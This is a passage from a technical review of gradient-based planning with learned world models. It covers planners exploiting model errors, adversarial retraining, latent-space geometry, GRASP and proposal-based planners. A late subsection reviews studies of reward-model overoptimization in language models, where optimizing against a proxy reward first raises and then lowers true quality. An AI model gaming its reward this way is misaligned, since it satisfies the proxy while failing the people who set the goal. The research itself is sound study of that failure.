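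The results suggest that smoothing helps against narrow errors, like those the model seems to make on PointMaze, and that fixing broad errors requires correct data. Online retraining failed on PointMaze, so a broad error there is unlikely, but missing data could still be a cause.

### Small differences that matter

Adversarial training teaches the model that slightly different actions have the same outcome, and for continuous actions that is false. How much this costs depends on how widely the recorded actions vary. Consider a linear model with one action, whose real effect is to move the agent 2 units per unit of action, and suppose that the recorded actions are normally distributed around zero. One can then solve for the slope $b$ that each kind of training produces. Random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ shrinks the true slope $\beta$ according to the spread $s$ of the recorded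 actions:

$$b = \beta\,\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}$$

For worst-case perturbations of size $\epsilon$, the loss to minimize is $\mathbb{E}\big[(|b-\beta||a| + \epsilon|b|)^2\big]$. The solution is the true slope when $\epsilon$ is below about $0.8\,s$ and zero when $\epsilon$ is above about $1.25\,s$. The table uses $\sigma = \epsilon = 0.08$.

| Spread of the recorded action | Slope after ordinary training | Slope after noise | Slope after worst-case perturbation |
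|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.99 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1.72 | 2 |
| 0.08 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0 | anything | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows the repair that a gradient planner needs. Where the recordings contain no information, ordinary training leaves an arbitrary slope for the planner to follow, and both kinds of retraining remove it. The drawback appears in the row above, where the recordings do contain the right answer but the retrained model has learned that the action does nothing. If an expert always held a tool at nearly the same angle, the retrained model will predict that tilting the tool has no effect. The planner will then stop exploiting the model's errors about tilting, but it also won't use tilting to solve a problem.

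With more inputs, smaller perturbations are enough to do harm. If $n$ inputs vary independently and matter equally, worst-case perturbations start to shrink the slopes at a size of $0.8\,s/\sqrt{n}$, which is about a quarter of the spread $s$ for a block of five two-dimensional actions. These thresholds don't carry over directly to DINO-WM, which is far from linear and receives perturbations on the encoded action, but the conflict between removing false slopes and keeping true ones still applies.

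Contact makes the problem worse. Suppose a pusher stands 0.05 from a block. A movement of 0.04 leaves the block where it is, and one of 0.06 pushes it. Perturbations of 0.08 teach the model that either movement could have either outcome, so it minimizes its error by predicting that the block moves a little in both cases. This blurring helps a gradient planner at first, because it creates a gradient towards the block where the real world has none. But the blurred predictions are too inaccurate for placing the block precisely.

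Agrawal and colleagues used perturbations on Push-T, their main contact task, that were a quarter of the size of those on PointMaze and Wall. They don't explain the choice, but it would make sense if larger perturbations blurred the contact. Blurring would also fit the decline of CEM on the heap of grains, since CEM doesn't need a smooth cost function and so would lose precision without gaining anything. In most other tests CEM did at least as well on the adversarially retrained model as on the original, so the loss of precision can't have been large on these tasks. The tasks' success criteria may tolerate it.

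One could avoid the conflict by executing the perturbed actions in a simulator and training on their real outcomes. This would combine the adversarial method's inputs with the online method's targets, but it would require a simulator call for every perturbation.

### Shaping the latent space

A third group of methods changes the latent space in which the model predicts. The ideal for a gradient planner is a space in which each action shifts the latent state by a fixed amount $B a_t$, whatever the state. The predicted cost is then

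$$\hat c(a) = \Big\| z_1 + B\sum_{t=1}^{H} a_t - z_{\text{goal}} \Big\|_2^2$$

This is a bowl without false minima, and gradient descent with a suitable step size always reaches the bottom.

Maes and colleagues found that LeWM's latent paths on Push-T became straighter during training, although no training term rewards this. They measured straightness by the angle between successive changes in the latent state. The paths ended up straighter than those of PLDM, which is trained with a term that rewards smooth paths. *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (2026) penalizes curvature directly, so that the distance between two latent states is closer to the length of the path between them.

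A straight latent space makes the cost easier to descend, but it doesn't make the slope correct. The latent space in the two-step example is already straight, and the planner still overshoots the goal. Straightening should therefore reduce search failures more than exploitation. The main planning results for LeWM use CEM, so they don't show how straightening affects a gradient planner.

The Gaussian regularizer in LeWM pushes all 192 directions of the latent state towards the same variance, which has a side effect on the planning cost. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Zheng et al., 2026) defines the "metric leverage" of a latent direction as its average contribution to the squared distance between two states, and shows that it equals twice the variance along that direction. Directions with equal variance therefore have equal leverage. If the five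 quantities that matter in Push-T (two coordinates each for the pusher and the block, and the block's angle) took up one direction each, they would contribute only 5/192 of the average squared distance, or 2.6%. The planner's gradient starts from the difference between the predicted state and the goal, so most of it would concern other features.

The measurements are consistent with this, at least qualitatively. Across pairs of Push-T images, the rank correlation between latent distance and real distance in the task was 0.13 for LeWM and 0.70 for DINO-WM. A separate network could still recover the positions accurately from LeWM's latent state, because it can amplify weak directions and the planner's distance doesn't.

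Hu and colleagues add a term to LeWM's training that rewards correlation between latent distances and real ones. This term requires the true state during training but not during planning. They tested how well the model ranks candidate plans by comparing the order by predicted cost with the order by true cost, with both costs measured in the model's latent space. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if the two orders agree on every pair of plans and 0 if they agree on half.

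| Task | LeWM | LeWM with the added term | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Reacher | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Cube | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| TwoRoom | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| PointMaze | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

The agreement rose on all five tasks, though each figure averages only 20 starting states. Agreement matters because a planner can exploit only errors that change the order of plans. Averaged over several search budgets, success rose by 0.3 to 11.7 percentage points with CEM and by 2.5 to 10.2 with iCEM.

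They also prove a bound on how much worse the chosen plan can be than the best of $M$ candidates, measured by the squared distance from the goal in the task's own variables. If $\rho$ is the correlation between latent and real distance to the goal among the candidates, and $s_q$ is the standard deviation of the real squared distances, then the part of the bound that comes from the latent space is

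$$2 s_q \sqrt{M(1-\rho)}$$

With 300 candidates and a correlation of 0.99, the bound allows a loss of 3.5 standard deviations. The best of 300 normally distributed candidates is only about 2.9 standard deviations better than the average, so the bound doesn't rule out choosing an average plan. The remaining part grows with the largest prediction error among the candidates, and gradient-based planning steers the search toward such errors. A model that ranks ordinary candidates well may therefore rank the plans found by the search badly, as in the AntMaze experiment of Liu and colleagues.

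Reshaping the latent space can also create a new source of error. In Chen and colleagues' models, the predictors learned to encode actions in a way that did not match real transitions.

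## Planners that rely less on the model's gradients

Agrawal and colleagues retrained the model on worst-case inputs to try to make its gradients safer for a planner to follow. Other groups leave the trained model as it is and change the planner. Some of their methods avoid backpropagating through the whole rollout, and others use the model mainly to compare plans that another network proposes.

### Why long plans are hard to optimize

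Gradient planning can fail on long plans even when the model is perfect. Suppose the state is a single number that the environment multiplies by a constant $\alpha$ at each step before adding the action, so $z_{t+1} = \alpha z_t + a_t$. After 50 steps,

$$z_{51} = \alpha^{50} z_1 + \sum_{t=1}^{50} \alpha^{50-t}\, a_t$$

A change to the last action changes the final state by the same amount, while a change to the first action is multiplied by $\alpha^{49}$. That factor is about 0.006 if $\alpha = 0.9$ and about 107 if $\alpha = 1.1$. Both derivatives are correct, because the environment itself shrinks the effect of early actions in the first case and amplifies it in the second.

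The difficulty arises when one state contains both kinds of feature. Suppose one feature has a factor of 0.9, the other has a factor of 1.1, and each has its own action. The largest second derivative of the predicted cost is about 10.5 for the fading feature and 131,000 for the growing one. Gradient descent diverges if its step size exceeds 2 divided by the largest second derivative, so the growing feature requires a tiny step. A step size that corrects the growing feature in one update shrinks the fading feature's distance to the goal by 0.008% per update, so halving that distance takes about 8,600 updates. Adam would handle this case because it scales the step separately for each coordinate, but it cannot separate the two features if the same action moves both.

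*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result for linear systems. If some direction of the state grows by a factor $\lambda > 1$ per step and the actions can push the state along it, the largest second derivative of the planning loss grows at least in proportion to $\lambda^{2(H-1)}$, where $H$ is the number of steps in the plan. Predicting five actions at a time doesn't remove the problem, because a factor of 1.1 per step becomes 1.61 per block and the total growth over the plan stays about the same.

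Long plans also need detours. In a successful Push-T trajectory that Psenka and colleagues plot, the feature distance to the goal rises before it falls, so a planner that looks for steady progress gets stuck.

These are search failures, not exploitation of model errors. Fixing them can make exploitation worse, because a planner that is better at minimizing the predicted cost is also better at finding the model's errors.

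### Treating the intermediate states as variables

Control engineers have long avoided the product of Jacobians by optimizing the states of a trajectory along with its actions. LatCo, short for latent collocation, which Rybkin and colleagues published in 2021, applies this to learned latent models. The planner chooses the actions and also a "virtual" state $s_t$ for every intermediate step. It fixes $s_1$ to the current latent state and $s_{H+1}$ to the goal, then minimizes the mismatch between neighbouring states:

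$$\min_{s_2,\dots,s_H,\;a_1,\dots,a_H}\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} \big\| f_\theta(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \big\|_2^2$$

The trajectory ends at the goal by construction, and the search has to make each transition agree with the model. Each term of the objective involves only two neighbouring states, so the gradient contains no long product, and the model can evaluate all the steps in parallel. In the example with two features, the nonzero second derivatives of this objective lie between 2 and 11 at any horizon, and gradient descent halves the mismatch within four updates.

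If the sum reaches zero, the virtual states are exactly the rollout of the actions, and the plan's predicted cost is zero. If some mismatch remains, the rollout of the same actions can end somewhere other than the final virtual state. Psenka and colleagues show a planner stuck this way, with a straight line of virtual states running through a barrier. All the mismatch is in the one transition that crosses the barrier, and no small change to the states or actions reduces it.

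Planning with virtual states also exposes the model to a stronger attack than planning with actions alone. An ordinary planner can change the predicted states only through the actions, which for a 50-step plan on Push-T means 100 numbers. A planner with virtual states can adjust every feature of every intermediate state. Psenka and colleagues took states far from the goal and moved each one slightly along the gradient of the distance between the model's next prediction and the goal. The model then predicted that the agent would reach the goal from the shifted state in a single step with an action of zero. This worked wherever the optimizer started.

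Suppose an agent stands at 0, its goal is at 10, and the latent state has $n$ extra features that never changed in the recordings. Suppose also that the model wrongly adds 0.5 to the predicted next position for each unit of change in any of these features. If the planner shifts every extra feature by $20/n$, the model predicts a jump to the goal. The shift creates a mismatch of $n\,(20/n)^2 = 400/n$, which is 400 with one extra feature but only 0.4 with 1,000, when each moves by 0.02. A jump of 10 units that the model doesn't predict would create a mismatch of 100, so with many extra features, shifting them lets the plan appear to reach the goal with far less mismatch.

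Rolling out the planned actions from the real state exposes this exploit, because the model then never produces the shifted features. The plan's predicted cost in the rollout is high, so it isn't an adversarial plan in the sense of Tian and colleagues. The planner has still exploited the model within its relaxed objective and has stopped searching for a plan that works.

### How GRASP handles the states

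Psenka and colleagues built GRASP (Gradient RelAxed Stochastic Planner) to keep the virtual states without following the model's gradients with respect to them. Its objective is

$$J = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \big\| f_\theta(\bar s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \big\|_2^2 + \gamma \sum_{t=1}^{H} \big\| f_\theta(\bar s_t, a_t) - z_{\text{goal}} \big\|_2^2$$

The bar means that the backward pass treats the state as a constant when it enters the model. The planner then works as follows:

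1. Place the virtual states along a straight line from the start to the goal, add noise to them, and set all actions to zero.
2. Update the actions and the virtual states by gradient descent on $J$.
3. Add random noise to the virtual states, but not to the actions, and return to step 2.
4. After every 100 such iterations, replace the virtual states with a real rollout of the current actions, and take 25 ordinary gradient steps on the predicted cost, backpropagating through the whole rollout.

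With the state gradient stopped, a virtual state only moves towards what the model predicts from the state before it:

$$s_{t+1} \leftarrow s_{t+1} - 2\eta_s\big(s_{t+1} - f_\theta(s_t,a_t)\big) + \sigma\,\xi$$

Here $\eta_s$ is the step size, $\sigma$ the noise level and $\xi$ a random normal vector. This update doesn't pull the states towards the goal, so on its own it would let them settle on the rollout of the planner's current actions. The second sum in $J$ therefore pushes each action to bring the next prediction closer to the goal.

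That requirement is greedy. For linear systems, Psenka and colleagues note that the method without noise converges to the greedy rollout, in which each action makes as much immediate progress as possible. In the corridor with the side door, that would mean walking into the wall. The noise creates detours by displacing a virtual state, perhaps towards the door. The first sum then pulls the preceding action towards reaching the displaced state. Because each state keeps returning to the model's prediction, it stays within a fixed distance of that prediction, whereas noise added during a rollout can build up from step to step.

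### Why the state gradients cannot simply go

Psenka and colleagues prove that a differentiable loss cannot enforce the model's dynamics without using its state gradients if the loss evaluates the model only at the plan's own states and actions. If the minimizers of such a loss are exactly the trajectories that obey the model, its gradient must depend on how the model responds to its state input.

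The proof uses a two-step plan with one free state in the middle. The loss depends on the model through two predictions, one from the start state and one from the middle state. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to the middle state contains the model's state Jacobian multiplied by the loss's sensitivity to the second prediction. The gradient can be independent of the Jacobian for every possible Jacobian only if that sensitivity is zero everywhere, which means the loss cannot depend on the second prediction.

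Suppose two models agree about the first step, which leads into room A or room B depending on the action. In one model, the second step reaches the goal only from A, and in the other only from B. A loss that ignores the second prediction has the same minimizers for both models, even though the correct plans differ.

GRASP's state updates therefore don't follow the gradient of any single loss, and the plans they settle on need not reach the goal. The periodic rollout corrects this by using the full gradient, including the state Jacobians. The theorem doesn't apply to sampling planners because they estimate how the outcome depends on the states by evaluating many different plans.

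### Success inside the model

Psenka and colleagues tested GRASP with DINO-WM models on 500 problems per setting, planning once without replanning. For every task and horizon, they tuned each planner separately and list the best setting. These are the success rates on long Push-T plans:

| Steps in the plan | CEM | Gradient descent | LatCo | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 61.4% | 51.0% | 15.0% | 59.0% |
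| 50 | 30.2% | 37.6% | 4.2% | 43.4% |
| 60 | 7.2% | 16.4% | 2.0% | 26.2% |
| 70 | 7.8% | 12.0% | 0.0% | 16.0% |
| 80 | 2.8% | 6.4% | 0.0% | 10.4% |

CEM falls from first place to well behind both gradient descent and GRASP as the plan grows, which fits the argument that random search degrades most when there are many coordinates. GRASP leads from 50 steps on, clearly at 60, but still fails nine times out of ten at 80. Its median successful search at 50 steps took 15 seconds, compared with 96 for CEM and 76 for gradient descent. The version of LatCo in this table minimizes the mismatch objective directly. Rybkin and colleagues designed the original for an agent that learns its model while it acts, so these figures are weak evidence of how well it works in that setting.

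GRASP's advantage over CEM disappears on shorter plans. CEM matched or beat GRASP in all nine comparisons, which covered plans of 10, 20 and 30 steps on Push-T, PointMaze and Wall. The widest margin was on Wall at 20 steps, where CEM solved 100% and GRASP 91.8%.

Removing parts of GRASP on 40-step Push-T plans shows what each contributes:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full GRASP | 59.0% |
| With gradients through the state inputs | 46.6% |
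| Without noise on the states | 54.8% |
| Without the periodic rollout | 1.6% |

Restoring the state gradients lowers the success rate by 12 points, far more than chance would explain with 500 problems. Removing the noise lowers it by 4 points, which could be chance. Without the periodic rollout the method hardly works, so the final plans depend heavily on ordinary gradient descent from a better starting point. Psenka and colleagues also added noise directly to an ordinary gradient planner. Its best version solved 55.8% of the problems, within sampling error of GRASP, but took much longer.

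Psenka and colleagues state that all their metrics measure success "under the learned world model", and neither the main text nor the appendix reports executing a plan in the simulator, so these figures don't show whether the plans work. Taken literally, this measure counts an adversarial plan as a success. On PointMaze, their gradient planner succeeded in 92% to 95% of cases in the model, whereas single gradient plans on DINO-WM succeeded in 22% to 24% when Zhou, Agrawal and their colleagues executed them. On Wall, CEM succeeded in 98% to 100% of cases in the model, against 32% to 74% for single executed plans in other groups' experiments. Different trained models, goals and settings could explain some of this, but a difference of about 70 points on PointMaze is what one would expect if many of the plans succeeded only in the model.

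*GRASP*, a set of conference slides by Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, gives the reason for trusting the action gradients. States have many features, but the recorded states occupy only a thin, low-dimensional region, and the model's predictions can change wildly with small moves out of it. Actions have few dimensions, and the slides describe them as "exhaustively covered during training". That is often too optimistic, as the repetitive expert demonstrations and the faulty Wall recordings showed. Stopping the state gradient doesn't correct a wrong action gradient, so GRASP would also overshoot the goal in the two-step example with the misjudged step length.

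The slides also include results for LeWM models. With 75-step plans, GRASP solved 70% of the Reacher problems and 68% of the Cube problems, compared with 42% and 50% for gradient descent and 38% and 64% for CEM. The slides mark different variants of GRASP for different tasks, and it is unclear from them whether anyone executed the plans.

### Combining samples, policies and gradients

CEM works poorly with many coordinates, and gradient descent works poorly from bad starting points, so several groups have combined them. Bharadhwaj, Xie and Shkurti interleaved CEM with gradient steps through the learned model in 2020, and Huang, Lale and colleagues introduced a similar planner, CEM-GD, in 2021. Both planners were meant to converge faster and scale better, which addresses search failure but not exploitation. A few gradient steps on each sampled plan could add as much error as a full CEM search,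 as in the earlier example with 100 coordinates. GRASP also has a hybrid version, which uses CEM instead of gradient descent in the periodic rollout. According to the slides, it scored 46% on 75-step Push-T plans with LeWM, compared with 26% for gradient descent and 22% for CEM.

Jyothir and colleagues tried plain gradient planning with learned world models in 2023. They drew hundreds of random plans from a normal distribution and improved each with several gradient steps. In a variant, they started from actions proposed by a trained policy network. According to *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026), gradient planning did worse than sampling-based planning in those experiments, and Jyothir and colleagues blamed the gradients without analysing them in detail.

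Spieler and Behnke's own planner takes far fewer gradient steps. It samples five three-step plans from a policy, makes a single gradient update to each, and executes the first action of the best one. It also penalizes plans for which several learned estimates of long-term value disagree, and it mixes in actions from the previous plan. It evaluates the world model 15 times per decision, compared with 9,216 times for the MPPI planner it replaces.

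They compared it with the two versions by Jyothir and colleagues, using the world model of Dreamer, an agent that learns a policy inside its model. The figures are average returns in the simulator, so higher is better:

| Method | Acrobot | Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer's policy alone | 134 | 751 | 182 | 575 |
| Gradient planning from random plans | 7 | 438 | 3 | 382 |
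| Gradient planning from a policy's plan | 144 | 591 | 158 | 556 |
| Dream-MPC | 147 | 836 | 298 | 632 |

Gradient planning that starts from random plans fails badly. Starting from a policy's plan helps a lot, but on three of the four tasks it still does worse than Dreamer's policy alone. Dream-MPC beats that policy on all four, although the difference on Acrobot is negligible. These returns come from executed actions, so they are better evidence than success inside a model, but each average covers only three trained agents.

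Dream-MPC's performance depends most on its starting plan. On Humanoid Run, a task in which a simulated human has to run, it scored 531 when a policy supplied the starting plans. When Spieler and Behnke used random starting plans instead, the score dropped to 7, even though they increased the candidates to 512 and the updates to five. With a weaker policy, taken from the TD-MPC2 agent, Dream-MPC improved on the policy but fell short of MPPI, averaging 433 to MPPI's 657 on one group of tasks. Gradient updates can also make a good starting plan worse. In a button-pressing task, the policy alone always succeeded, while Dream-MPC succeeded two times out of three. Longer horizons and more updates sometimes lowered the scores as well, and Spieler and Behnke suspect that errors in the model are the cause.

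### Letting the model choose among proposals

Liu and colleagues rely even more on good starting plans, arguing that a world model is better at judging plans than at optimizing them. Ranking a fixed set of plans only requires the model's errors to be similar across the set, whereas improving a plan by gradient descent also requires accurate gradients.

Their earlier experiment on AntMaze showed the model picking the best of eight plans at chance level when long gradient searches had produced them. They repeated the test with eight plans from a network that imitates recorded behaviour:

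| Source of the eight plans | Best plan picked | True error of the picked plan | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded actions from similar states | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Learned proposals | 22% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

Chance is 12.5%. The model ranks recorded actions most accurately, but those actions ignore the goal, so even the ones it picks end far from it. The learned proposals take the goal into account and stay close enough to the recordings that the model's errors are small. When the model chose among 100 proposals on the states used in the earlier experiment, the true error was 20.2, lower than gradient search achieved after any number of updates.

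The planner built on this, CriticJEPA, works in three stages at each of its time scales. A proposal network generates many plans from the current state and the goal. It has learned from recorded stretches of behaviour, using the state that the agent actually reached as the goal. The planner can then make a few gradient updates to every proposal, with a penalty on moving away from it:

$$J(a) = \hat c(a) + \frac{\lambda}{d}\,\big\|a - a_{\text{prop}}\big\|_2^2, \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

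where $d$ is the number of coordinates in the plan. Finally, the planner rolls out all the plans and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost, without the penalty. Liu and colleagues compared it with the gradient search designed for the same models, which makes up to 90 updates from random starting plans. The agent replanned during each episode, and the success rates average three trained models:

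| Task | Gradient search | One proposal, no model | Model picks among proposals | Model picks after five updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 67.6% | 44.7% | 78.7% | 89.1% |
| Push-T, two time scales | 43.3% | 34.7% | 52.0% | 57.3% |
| Push-T, three time scales | 9.3% | 18.0% | 18.7% | 22.7% |
| Cube, two time scales | 49.3% | 100% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Cube, three time scales | 48.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
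| FourRoom | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On AntMaze, the version with five updates used about a twenty-sixth of the computation of gradient search. Choosing among many proposals does much better than executing one on both AntMaze and two-level Push-T, which supports the claim that the world model is useful for evaluating proposals. On Cube and FourRoom, a single proposal already solves every problem, so the success comes from the proposal network and the world model adds nothing.

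The results don't support abandoning gradients. On one AntMaze model, two gradient updates raised success from 84.0% to 94.7%. Success was 91.3% after 10 updates and 90.7% after 20, but this decline could be chance, since each figure covers 150 episodes. The model also ranked the learned proposals poorly, with a correlation of only 0.28 between its ranking and the true one. The gradient search started from random plans, while CriticJEPA started from learned ones. Liu and colleagues list no long search that starts from the proposals and omits the penalty, so the gain from better starting plans can't be separated from the gain from stopping early.

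Their repeated runs show that the gradient search was unreliable even where the model was good enough. Three runs on the same 50 AntMaze tasks, with the same model and different random starting plans, solved 68%, 80% and 68% of the tasks, and 92% were solved at least once. The upper time scales set subgoals inside walls 2.3% of the time in failed attempts and 0.9% in successful ones. Choosing among proposals cut the share of such subgoals over all tasks from 2.3% to 0.3%.

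### Policies trained by backpropagation through the model

An agent can also use the model's gradients before it acts. Dreamer, which Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a policy network $\pi_\phi$ on imagined rollouts. The policy chooses each action from the predicted state, and the training adjusts the policy's weights $\phi$, where a planner would adjust the actions themselves. The gradient still passes through the model, but the factor at each step changes from $A_t$ to

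$$A_t + B_t\,\Pi_t, \qquad \Pi_t = \frac{\partial \pi_\phi}{\partial z}(\hat z_t)$$

because a change in the state now also changes the next action. This can help with long horizons. In the example with $\alpha = 1.1$, a policy that subtracts 0.3 times the state brings the factor down to 0.8, so early errors fade instead of growing 107-fold.

The policy is still trained to minimize a predicted cost, so it can learn to exploit the model's errors as a planner does, and over many more updates. Three things work against this. The policy uses one set of weights for every state, which leaves less room to tailor actions to an error at a particular state. It also observes the real state at each step, which corrects it much as replanning would. Finally, Dreamer keeps collecting data with its current policy, so when actions work only in the model, it records their failure and trains the model on it.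 An agent that learns from fixed recordings lacks this last correction.

How much exploitation of model errors remains in practice is an open question. Dream-MPC improved Dreamer's policy by taking further gradient steps through the same kind of model, which shows that the policy had not gained all it could from the model. But Spieler and Behnke report returns for these policies, not the gap between predicted and real returns. *Model Predictive Control with Differentiable World Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* adjusts the policy's weights while the agent acts, using gradients through imagined rollouts of a model trained on fixed data. It reports consistent gains over strong methods on a standard benchmark of recorded behaviour. Higher returns show that the gradients were useful on balance, but the policy may still exploit the model in some states.

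## When the reward is learned as well

In most of the experiments so far, the goal was an image, and the planner used a fixed formula to measure the distance from the predicted end state to that image. Many tasks have no goal image, so engineers train a second network to predict the reward in each state, and often a value function to estimate the reward after the plan ends. The planner then searches for actions whose predicted states have high estimated reward, so an error in either the predicted states or the reward estimates can make a bad plan look good.

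### Two errors in one gradient

Let $\ell_\psi$ be the learned cost network, which outputs the predicted reward with its sign reversed, and let $\ell$ be the true cost of a state. The planner adds up the predicted costs along the rollout, and the backward pass collects a slope from the cost network at every step:

$$\hat c(a) = \sum_{t=2}^{H+1} \ell_\psi(\hat z_t), \qquad g_{H+1} = \nabla \ell_\psi(\hat z_{H+1}), \qquad g_t = \nabla \ell_\psi(\hat z_t) + A_t^\top g_{t+1}$$

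The gradient for action $a_t$ is still $B_t^\top g_{t+1}$. The backward pass now starts from the derivative of a trained reward network, instead of the exact derivative of the known formula used with a goal image. Like the world model, the reward network was trained only to match target outputs, not derivatives.

Take a plan of one step. The world model predicts that it ends in $\hat z$, and in reality it ends in $z$. The model-simulator gap then splits into two parts:

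$$\Delta = \underbrace{\ell(z) - \ell_\psi(z)}_{\text{scoring error}} + \underbrace{\ell_\psi(z) - \ell_\psi(\hat z)}_{\text{effect of the prediction error}}$$

The effect of the prediction error on the cost is roughly $\nabla\ell_\psi(\hat z)\cdot(z-\hat z)$. If the cost network has a slope of size $m$ in each of $n$ features, a prediction error of length $d$ can lower the predicted cost by up to $m\sqrt{n}\,d$. With many features, a small error can therefore move the state to a point where the cost network is badly wrong.

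The chain rule shows how a planner finds such errors. Write the world model's action Jacobian as the true one plus an error, $B + \delta B$, and the cost network's slope as the true slope plus an error, $q + \delta q$. The planner follows the product:

$$(B+\delta B)^\top (q + \delta q) = B^\top q + \delta B^\top q + B^\top \delta q + \delta B^\top \delta q$$

Only $B^\top q$ leads to a better plan. The last term is zero if either network has the right slopes.

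Suppose that the latent state has 1,000 extra features that are irrelevant to the task and have the same value in every real state. The predicted cost has a slope of 0.5 in each feature, with random signs, and the cost network's training data could not reveal these slopes because the features never varied. The world model wrongly shifts each feature by 0.01 per unit of each action coordinate, also with random signs. The plan has 100 coordinates, and the true cost is flat around it. The planner moves each coordinate by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the predicted cost.

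| World model | Cost network | Change in predicted cost | Change in true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact | exact | 0 | 0 |
| shifts the extra features | exact | 0 | 0 |
| exact | responds to the extra features | 0 | 0 |
| shifts the extra features | responds to the extra features | about −1.3 | 0 |

In the last row, the squared distance between the predicted and the real end state is only about 0.1, and the cost network would have scored the real end state correctly. A goal image would have penalized this drift by adding 0.1 to the predicted cost, because the goal has the extra features at their usual values. A squared distance also can't fall below zero, while the output of a cost network may have no lower bound.

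Some of the earlier remedies don't carry over to a learned reward. Psenka and colleagues stop their planner from exploiting the world model's state input by treating that input as a constant, which works because the actions still receive a gradient. A network that scores states has no other input, so treating the state as a constant would leave it with no gradient. The adversarial retraining of Agrawal and colleagues targets the squared prediction error, which counts all features equally, so it doesn't single out the small errors that most change a cost network's output.

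### Planners with a learned value function

TD-MPC2, the agent whose policy supplied some of Dream-MPC's starting plans, plans with MPPI over a short horizon and adds a learned value for the last predicted state. In terms of costs, the planner minimizes

$$J(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{t-1}\,\ell_\psi(\hat z_t, a_t) + \gamma^{H}\,\hat C(\hat z_{H+1})$$

where $\hat C$ is the estimated cost of everything after the plan and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. If everything except $\hat C$ is exact and $\hat C$ is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, the chosen plan is at most $2\gamma^H\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. With three steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, the discount removes only 3% of the error, so a short plan depends almost entirely on the value function.

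*TD-M(PC)²* (2025) reports that TD-MPC2's value function persistently overestimates how well the agent will do on complex locomotion tasks. In benchmark results, TD-MPC2 failed to learn good behaviour on many tasks with many-jointed humanoids. The overestimation arises because the value function's training target for one state includes its own estimate for the next state, assuming that the policy network chooses the next action. The policy learns to pick actions that the value function rates highly, so it favours overrated ones, and the target passes the error back to earlier states. The planner collects the data, so the agent may never have tried the actions its policy prefers.

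The remedy keeps the policy close to what the planner did. Each recorded transition stores the normal distribution $\mu_t$ from which MPPI drew its actions, and the policy $\pi$ minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\hat C(z,a)\big] - \alpha\,\mathcal{H}[\pi] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[-\log\mu_t(a\mid z)\big]$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ rewards variety in the actions. The last term is a density penalty, applied during policy training instead of planning. The penalty for an action 0.2 away from the mean of $\mu_t$ is $2\beta$ higher than for the mean action if the planner's spread was 0.1, and only $0.08\beta$ higher if it was 0.5. The penalty is useful because the agent carried out actions drawn from this distribution, so the recordings contain their real consequences.

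*Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) builds on this method and also changes the value function's training target and the terminal value that MPPI uses. It leaves the world model and the MPPI search unchanged. Both papers therefore treat the learned scoring as the main weakness. Neither tests a gradient planner, although the policy's training does follow the value function's gradient with respect to the action.

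### Overoptimized reward models

The cleanest measurements of how a learned reward fails under optimization come from language models, where the reward model scores text that was actually generated, so no world model can contribute errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the standard experiment in 2022. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained proxy reward models on its judgements, and optimized a language model against the proxies. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold reward at first rises with the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the outputs have moved from the original model's, and then declines.

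One of their optimizers was best-of-$n$, which draws $n$ answers from the original model and returns the one that the proxy rates highest. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted its gain in gold reward with

$$d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is gone at twice that distance. Best-of-$n$ works like a sampling planner that never refits its distribution. Its KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 4.7 for 300 samples and 8.1 for 9,000, so thirty times as many samples increase $d$ by only 31%. This agrees with the earlier calculation that a large batch from one distribution does far less harm than many rounds of refitting.

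*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) found that larger reward models give higher gold scores, but that the size of the optimized model made little difference across the two sizes tested. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but with a smaller gain each round. Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how the decline depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* therefore studies how much reward a given number of human comparisons can support, whatever method turns them into a reward.

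Tian and colleagues group the adversarial plans produced by CEM and MPPI with these, and the true outcome of their CEM plans on Wall rose and then declined in the same way.

No experiment seems to have isolated the effect of gradient-based planning against a learned reward. The language-model studies have a learned reward but no world model, and most of the gap measurements on latent world models use a fixed distance to a goal as the objective. Dream-MPC plans with gradients through both a learned world model and a learned reward, but Spieler and Behnke report its returns, which combine all sources of error. A direct test would execute the plan after every gradient step and record the scoring error and the effect of the prediction error separately. Both can be computed in a simulator where the true reward is known.

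### Judging imagined futures by the present reward function

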